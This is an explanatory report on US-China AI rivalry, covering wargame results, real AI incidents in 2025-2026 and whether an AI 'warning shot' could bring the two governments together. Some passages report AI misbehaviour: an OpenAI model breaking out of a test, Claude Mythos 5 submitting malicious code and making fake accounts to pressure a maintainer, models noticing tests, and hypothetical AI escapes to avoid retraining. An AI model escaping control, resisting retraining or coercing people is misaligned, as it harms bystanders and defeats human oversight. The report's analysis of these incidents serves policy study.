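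In quite a few games, the country in second place attacked when the leading country was close to success, typically with a cyberattack meant to halt its research or steal the result. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories. The facilitators became much more worried about war, because a losing team could see the winner's AI as a threat to its country's existence and feel justified in striking first.

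Fearon's theory of preventive war predicts this behaviour. The facilitators came to favour having both sides promise in advance that whoever wins will leave the other's system of government alone. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms. They recognise that the winner might break its promise, so the commitment problem remains. They suggest building technical safeguards into the AI systems, which would require each country to let the other inspect its most sensitive projects.

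Theft of model weights and research secrets occurred constantly. A late theft often destabilised the game, since a team that had thought it was safely ahead suddenly had a rival again. It sometimes led to attacks, sometimes to negotiations, and occasionally to neither. These outcomes support the bargaining model, in which a theft can make either attack or negotiation more likely. RAND's newer Breakwater simulation, the subject of *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), focuses on what triggers preventive cyberattacks.

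In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to launch its most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed out of concern for safety. Yet many of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, and were probably more concerned about the danger than most politicians would be. Stopping before the final stage was easier, and games in which players did so often avoided catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

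The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also runs exercises in which players represent governments, leading AI companies and people who work on AI safety. Another player controls the AI systems, whose goals may or may not match those of their makers. In one game, the American president was competent and very worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another game, which the players called "Optimal China", where the Chinese leadership was competent and very worried about AI, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

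China failed because it had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want to stop. In the game with the worried American president, China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, since the alternative was losing the race. It couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The results match the bargaining model, in which a warning that frightens only the country behind doesn't produce a freeze. But each game was played only once, and another group might have played it differently. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have been bolder. It also had little time, because "Optimal China" began only about nine months before superintelligence.

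In "Optimal China", conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more valuable, because each month's new chips added proportionally more to the computing power that remained. An attack intended to slow the AI race could therefore give the US and China a stronger reason to fight over the island.

These games are not independent evidence for the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The group drew on tabletop exercises in writing *AI 2040*, and the game with the worried American president begins from a very similar premise. Any error in the group's view of the world could therefore appear in both the games and the scenarios.

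CSIS has instead tried to address the shortage of Chinese players by having an AI agent play Beijing. In its game on 21 July 2026, Republican and Democratic members of two House committees played Washington. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario is set in summer 2027, when Chinese forces are effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side divides its tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and wins a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

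The agent first disrupted ports on America's West Coast for three to five days. As the Americans spread their defences, it moved on to software and data they had left exposed. It did little permanent damage, but it delayed American forces just as Washington had to decide whether to mobilise. CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, and it may well be a good imitation of Chinese hackers. But the game consisted of attacking and defending, so it offers no evidence about when Chinese leaders would prefer to negotiate.

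### How much the games can prove

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises "is not prediction but preparedness". The designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, so they want to find out in advance what information, capabilities and plans officials would wish they had. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem or how they connect. They want to run each scenario many more times before judging which policy is best. By that standard, the four runs of Robot Insurgency are useful for identifying questions, such as how to set up a back channel, but unreliable for estimating probabilities.

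The choice of players is one reason for caution. Only 17 of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency were current or former American officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. In another run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Intelligence Rising was less American, with 21 of its 43 games in Britain and seven in the United States, but its players came mostly from circles already interested in AI and its risks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND has since helped run for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises widened the range of players but did not include anyone who advises Xi Jinping.

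This gap affects some results more than others. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese team was at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and often more consistent, because American elections kept upsetting earlier agreements. This may be true of the real China, or it may be how Western players imagine a government without competitive elections. The facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles. The finding that second-placed teams attack depends less on how well players understand China, since American teams did it too.

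Designers also influence the results through the rules. In RAND's exercises, players discuss a prepared list of options and can easily overlook any that are missing from it. Intelligence Rising's designers set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly explains their finding that governments were usually too slow. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they warn readers about this.

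In some simulations, the organisers script the escalation. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of playing a Chinese general in a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In the scenario, an AI-enabled weapon malfunctions and kills American troops, American ships then start patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the United States and China come close to war. The scenario is plausible, but because the organisers wrote these events for the players to react to, it isn't evidence that such accidents lead to escalation.

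Two hours is also very little time. Kennedy's advisers first preferred bombing Cuba, and he had six days to settle on a blockade instead. If RAND had run that crisis as an exercise and asked the advisers for a recommendation after an hour's discussion, it would probably have reported that American officials choose to bomb. Real crises give leaders time to change their minds, and a president can overrule his advisers. But time can also make a crisis worse, as anger builds and military preparations become harder to reverse.

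Finally, players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. They can use nuclear weapons without killing anyone, which probably makes them too willing to escalate. They also never feel the fear that seems to have made Khrushchev more willing to compromise, which would make them cooperate too rarely. A player who cheats on a treaty loses little when the game ends, whereas a government would have to deal with the same rival for years. Most of these differences would make a game more warlike than reality, so the low rate of agreement in Intelligence Rising is a doubtful guide to what real governments would do.

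Comparisons within a game provide more useful evidence because the players and rules stay the same. In Robot Insurgency, players who had discussed fighting China in the first hour asked for its help in the second. In between, they had mainly learned who was responsible for the attack, though it had also spread. RAND's designers have suggested running the scenario again with players who can trace the attack quickly, which would help show whether knowing the source sooner leads to better decisions.

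## How have real AI shocks moved Washington and Beijing so far?

Since January 2025, the American and Chinese governments have responded to a series of real AI shocks and, unlike players in a tabletop exercise, have had to live with the consequences. None of these shocks was a crisis in the strict sense, because no leader in either capital appears to have seen a threat to basic values, a deadline and a higher chance of war all at once. The shocks can still show how the two governments handle alarming news about AI when war is not imminent.

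### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights anyone could download. It did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest American models. DeepSeek had said the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out research and earlier experiments, but it startled investors who thought building a leading model required billions. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

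Both governments responded by competing and did not start talks on AI. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign a joint statement that China signed. In April the administration began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. In Beijing, Xi Jinping met leading technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, within a month of the release.

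The surprise of R1 gave people in Washington a new argument for racing, but trade had more influence on what they did about chips. The administration restricted the H20 in the middle of a tariff war and reversed the restriction three months later, in July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. That quick reversal suggests that fear of DeepSeek was not the main reason for the restriction. Trump's promise to scrap Biden's AI order also came long before anyone in Washington had heard of DeepSeek.

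### Spies who used an American model

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Beijing denied involvement.

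Two weeks earlier, Trump and Xi had met in South Korea and agreed to a trade truce. China promised to lift its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The spying report had no visible effect on that deal. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. But in December the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped plans to punish China's spy ministry for a separate hacking campaign because it wanted to protect the truce. A few days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

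Within a month of the accusation, Washington had relaxed its controls on AI hardware. The 2023 balloon, by contrast, led the secretary of state to cancel a visit. The reactions differed partly because Americans could see the balloon, whereas the accusation came in a company's technical report that left most of the victims unnamed. The two governments had also spent much of 2025 showing how badly they could hurt each other, through American tariffs and Chinese controls on rare earths, so by November both had a strong reason to ignore an insult.

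### Mythos and the May summit

China had raised AI as an area for cooperation at the South Korea meeting. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks followed, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By early May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was suggesting that AI might be discussed in Beijing.

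Mythos could alarm American officials even though an American company built it, which gave them something in common with officials in Beijing. Other companies usually match a lead in hacking tools within months, and the flaws these tools exploit also expose American banks and hospitals. On a simple reading of the bargaining model, which leaves out these risks, Mythos should have made Washington less interested in talking because it showed that an American company was ahead.

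Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had constructive exchanges about AI and agreed to hold a government dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Most of the meeting's substance concerned other issues. China made commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft, Asia Times (2026) reported. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition.

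Of all the shocks, Mythos is the most likely to have produced some cooperation, though the case has weaknesses. Trump had been planning a visit to China since the autumn, and Beijing was the first to bring up AI, months before Mythos became public. CNAS also argued for talks without mentioning Mythos, mainly on military grounds, including human control of nuclear weapons and the danger of accidents such as a collision between two drone ships. Still, after six months of silence following South Korea, Washington and Beijing reached an agreement within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Mythos seems to have helped put AI on Washington's agenda, though probably not on Beijing's.

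### Two attacks in July

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test, came closer to a warning shot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Delangue concluded that open models keep everyone safer, which is also China's position. At the same meeting, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for shared incident reporting.

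A second July incident had hardly any visible diplomatic effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

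The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This should interest Beijing as much as London or Washington, because it suggests that a model can identify an action as harmful and still take it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

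Several facts probably explain why governments did not treat the incident as a matter for diplomacy. A British agency had been testing an American model, nobody in China was a victim, and the software project survived. The detailed explanations came out in October, three months after the event, so this was far from the sudden public shock that Birkland thinks can focus attention. Most importantly, neither rival could blame the other or needed its help, so foreign ministers had nothing to act on, even though experts could learn a great deal about AI from the incident.

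### An accusation sixteen days before a summit

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms", September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is less serious than stealing model weights, because the copier gets much of the model's behaviour but not the model itself.

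Xi went ahead with his White House visit, scheduled for 24 September. The public accusation had probably not surprised him, because Washington had already made the same complaint in private. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (November 2026). *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that by late July officials were already planning AI talks for September, before the visit. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit's agenda.

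The first dialogue took place just before the summit, alongside trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the trade talks, met in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control".

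The written results were short. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both governments' statements, and they are nearly the same:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
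| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the old one. The change is mostly branding. It could cause trouble later if an American official used "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, since the two governments would then disagree about which accidents they had promised to report.

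Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met. The summit therefore mostly confirmed what Bessent and He had prepared. It also produced a two-month extension of the trade truce and an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called none of this a major breakthrough, but quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the working groups as an attempt to make stability more durable.

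Trump's public scorn does not rule out Bessent's private proposal, because an incident channel does not restrict any American company and a president who opposes regulation can accept it. Xi risked little with his words. Roytburg notes that Xi nearly repeated what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that the line let Beijing present itself as the responsible power while it lobbied for looser chip controls.

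### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just resigned over a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and he returned to the job within two weeks. The mood at the meeting was still warm, and Trump told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

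There are at least three versions of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. In Trump's, they agreed on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it meant. In "The AI arms race has a new front", Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On the same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

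The Chinese version is more modest. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists an agreement to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Russian edition, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to increase contacts, guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not present this as an agreed commitment.

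Bessent went furthest, telling CNBC the day after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America (November 2026) reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

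Bessent described two different rules, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of AI not being autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might also break the first, and both militaries have good reasons to want such systems. Without a written text, each government can follow whichever version suits its weapons.

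A written agreement would not settle everything, because nobody outside a command centre can see whether a human made the decision. Unlike compliance with the 1963 test ban, such a promise could not be verified from a distance.

### The incident channel is still a plan

The two governments agreed in September to establish an AI incident channel, but there is no public sign that it has opened. In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent still described it as a plan (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that work was continuing and that the governments also intended to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models.

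On 17 November, two days before Shenzhen, public statements had not specified such basic details as who would staff the channel, what level of harm would trigger a warning or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The second round of the dialogue was still due then. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after the summit mentions neither a second round nor the channel.

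Slow progress over two months isn't evidence of bad faith. Washington and Moscow took almost eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline, and a line between two leaders doesn't need a definition of an incident, as an AI channel does. If the AI channel had existed in July, officials would have had to decide whether a model harassing one software maintainer counted as an incident. Even if the channel opened, it would be unclear whether Beijing would answer, given how often it has left military hotlines unanswered.

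### How much the shocks explain

For each shock, the public record offers at least one other explanation of what the two governments did next.

| Shock | Washington's response | Beijing's response | Effect on relations | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Restricted a chip, then allowed it again | Embraced DeepSeek | More racing, no talks | A tariff war and existing policy |
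| Claude spying campaign, November 2025 | Questions in Congress; better chips for China a month later | Denial | Truce held | The new trade deal |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Willingness to discuss AI | Agreed to a dialogue | First step towards regular talks | Visit already planned; China had raised AI first |
| UK test, July 2026 | No visible diplomatic step | No visible diplomatic step | None visible | No victims and a slow explanation |
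| Distillation accusation, September 2026 | Went ahead with the summit | Sent Xi as planned | Dialogue and planned channel | Officials had arranged the talks in July |

Trade is the strongest competing explanation for the talks between Washington and Beijing. The leaders had met three times in 2026 by the end of November, on dates that followed from the trade truce and the calendar of international summits. Bessent and He ran both the AI talks and the trade talks. Both governments wanted calm for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States needed rare earths and buyers for its farmers' crops, and Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, so a farm deal would help him at home. China wanted lower tariffs and better chips. Both also wanted oil to get through the Strait of Hormuz after the American war with Iran.

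Chinese state media and commentators gave another explanation in July. They said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had signed up 28 mostly developing countries as AI partners. This may be partly right, since a leading country that expects to lose its lead has more reason to negotiate. But American officials did not act as if they wanted to freeze the race. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead, and he thought China was probably many years behind in making chips.

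A third explanation is public alarm about AI, which the shocks helped to create. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trade can explain why Trump and Xi met and stayed polite, but it can't easily explain why their officials spent part of the time on an incident channel, which does nothing to boost exports.

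If Mythos and the July attacks had never happened, the leaders would almost certainly still have met and extended their truce. They might well have agreed to some talks on AI, given China's earlier interest. The shocks influenced the incident channel most. In May the Chinese government spoke only of a dialogue. The idea that the two governments would warn each other about incidents entered the public talks in September, after a summer in which American models had attacked real targets. This inference rests only on timing, and the record of what Bessent and He said is still secret.

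The shocks did not reduce the rivalry. Washington announced new chip controls three days before Shenzhen and accused Chinese companies sixteen days before Xi's visit, but neither step stopped the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the relationship as a fragile détente under strain from the same chip controls. The two countries are still racing but have added a little regular contact. That contact may be more durable than it appears, since it has survived several accusations that could have ended it, or it may depend on two presidents who currently want to avoid a quarrel.

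The next few weeks could help show which of these possibilities is right. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed but officials kept building the incident channel, that would be good evidence that both governments want the channel for its own sake.

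## What would decide whether an AI warning shot brings the rivals together?

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 did little lasting damage, and none forced either president to make a quick decision. A worse one might, for example if an AI system escaped from an American company, spread through rented servers and shut down hospitals in both countries for a week. Some people who work on AI risk think such a warning shot would bring Washington and Beijing together. Others expect it to change little, or to speed up the race.

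### Why it might unite them

If an AI system copied itself across the internet, neither government could remove every copy alone, because some would be running on machines that only the other could seize. In April 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren told researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing that neither country could manage such risks alone, and that working together on them would be a strategic choice, not a concession. They write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

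An AI system that deceived its operators would probably alarm Beijing at least as much as Washington. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The Party wants to control what AI models say, so it has reason to fear a model that hides what it is doing.

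*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation reduces the risk of both an AI disaster and a decisive victory for the rival, so governments that understood the risks of a race should prefer to cooperate. On this view, the main obstacle is that leaders don't understand those risks, and a disaster could help them do so. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also call mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

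Research papers have described deceptive AI for years without producing a treaty. Real harm might be more likely to lead to one, because governments tend to regulate after something has gone wrong. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum essay, points out that after a visible failure, safety advocates could ask politicians to respond to something that had happened instead of acting on a prediction. Some AI executives have said much the same about themselves. The essay quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

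The essay also explains why such failures have become more plausible. Companies now replace their models often, so a model that expected its makers to retrain it might attempt a clumsy escape while it still could. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might overestimate its chances of escaping. Early writers on AI risk had expected a dangerous system to behave well until it was strong enough to win. After an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026, a reader commented that this seemed like the kind of event the essay had described.

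*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a scenario in which such an event leads to a deal. Governments shut down a dangerous AI system, delete every copy and recognise that worse is likely to come. Washington and Beijing would each like to stop, but each fears that the other will carry on, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and check each other's compliance. The American players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game took the first of these steps when they sought Beijing's help against rogue AI agents, but the game ended long before anyone had to negotiate limits.

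### Why it might not

Covid-19 is the sceptics' favourite example. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls telling colleagues early in 2021 to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, it would not manage AI. He thought AI was a much harder case because enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead with it, while only a few researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work. Soares wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even after a pandemic that had killed millions.

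Readers of the essay replied that governments had acted sensibly on other dangers. They had repaired computers before the year 2000, tracked asteroids and, through the American Nunn–Lugar programme, helped former Soviet states secure their nuclear weapons. A government can also fail at something easy and then manage something harder. Covid is therefore weak evidence that governments never learn from disasters. It is a more worrying precedent for the United States and China in particular, because they spent the pandemic blaming each other.

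People can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not fail in a way people could survive, so any warning shot would come from a weaker AI, and companies could explain it away. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, companies might say the real problem was misuse and the world needed better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies might say a smarter model would have noticed.

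It would be tempting to treat the failure as a bug, because companies can usually make bad behaviour rarer. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and changed the design. AI companies can seldom explain a model's behaviour so precisely. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that they retrain the model until the behaviour mostly disappears, without knowing what caused it.

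People might not even agree that AI was to blame. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI causes deaths in intensive care. The industry might suppress the true cause, or the public might not believe it. Even if everyone accepted it, some people might argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. The next such event would then worry people less because it would be familiar.

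*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, finding that a warning shot can speed up a race. Its formal model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. In a simplified version, let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from a disaster, *a* the chance that a country's own AI is safe, and *b* the chance that its rival's AI is safe.

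- Deploying first is worth aV − (1 − a)D.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − b)D.
- The advantage of going first is the difference, aV + (a − b)D.

If a country trusts both systems equally, a − b is zero and D drops out, so learning that a disaster would be worse than expected doesn't reduce the pressure to go first. If the country trusts its own system more, a larger D makes going first more attractive. Many governments would probably trust their own system more, since each knows its own precautions better than its rival's.

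The model compares winning the race only with losing it. The table adds a third possibility, a freeze that both sides can verify and that is worth 50 to each. Its numbers are invented, with V set at 100, a at 90% and b at 70%.

| | Before the accident (D = 50) | After the accident (D = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | 85 | 40 |
| Letting the rival deploy first | −15 | −150 |
| Advantage of going first | 100 | 190 |
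| Verified freeze | 50 | 50 |

After the accident, a country is even more eager to beat its rival, but it would now prefer a freeze to winning, which it would have turned down before. The same fear can therefore lead to a faster race or to an agreement, depending on whether a freeze that both sides trust is available. This is a good reason to take the sceptics seriously, but not to conclude that warning shots are useless.

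### Shared attribution

Both governments would first have to decide whether the incident was an accident or an attack. If Beijing thought the United States had launched the system against Chinese hospitals, proof that the system was dangerous would only strengthen the case for retaliation. In Robot Insurgency, players turned towards Beijing mainly because they learned that no government was responsible.

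Nuclear accidents are easier to trace. Instruments in other countries detected fallout from Chernobyl as it crossed Europe. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and led to new American rules but no treaty. Two accidents are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments are more likely to agree on new rules when the harm has crossed a border and its source is clear.

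An AI accident could easily cross borders and still leave its source in doubt. The clearest evidence might be the American company's own records, which Chinese investigators could suspect were forged. They would learn more by examining the escaped model, but Washington would be reluctant to send Beijing the weights. Investigators would also need to work quickly. The detailed explanation of the UK institute's test in July 2026 took three months to appear, and two governments close to a confrontation would not wait that long.

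Investigators could agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren adapted intelligence agencies' practice of watching for early indicators of a crisis into a method for detecting loss of control. If Chinese and American specialists followed similar indicators, they would be more likely to recognise the same event, though they might still disagree about how to interpret the same evidence.

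### A channel already in use

A government is more likely to believe a message if its officials know the sender. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued after the September summit that Washington and Beijing needed "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis. The history of the two countries' hotlines supports this. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, the American ambassador got some messages through with the help of people he had come to know long before it.

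Frequent contact between specialists would also help leaders get accurate answers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts from both governments to share information on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. Limits on AI might come later, once some trust had returned. This approach is slow, but experts who already met every month could probably settle in an hour a technical question that would otherwise go through two foreign ministries.

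The agencies behind the channel must be able to act on what they hear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. The United States is particularly weak here because its agencies' leadership can change every four years. A Chinese official could spend three years getting to know an American counterpart who then leaves after an election.

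### Verification and drafts ready for use

In the table above, frightened governments choose a freeze only because each can check that the other has stopped. The technology for checking this is not ready. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, while inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. One answer is to build controls into the chips. An early study of a flexible version of these controls estimated that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and RAND thought developing and deploying such mechanisms might take several years.

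A deal made in the first week would therefore have to rely on cruder checks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests monitoring energy use to spot unauthorised training runs and using remote sensing to find undeclared data centres. These methods would probably work best for a simple rule, such as shutting down a few very large sites completely. Checking that a site had stopped training new models while still serving hospitals would be much harder. The 1963 test ban set a precedent by covering only the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

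Rivals can develop better verification methods together before they agree on limits. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, which helped to verify a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) recommends the experiment as a model for AI, where the two countries would probably track the use of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse would put such work in an American nuclear laboratory, outside any secret AI project, so that foreign scientists could take part.

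Officials would also need a draft agreement. The ozone treaty shows how much preparation can help. Scientists had warned since 1974 that some industrial chemicals might destroy the ozone layer. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a UN body was already working on the problem and the chemical industry was developing substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, after more than ten years of preparation.

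Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a complete agreement on AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), because they think leaders will need measures ready once they decide to act. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

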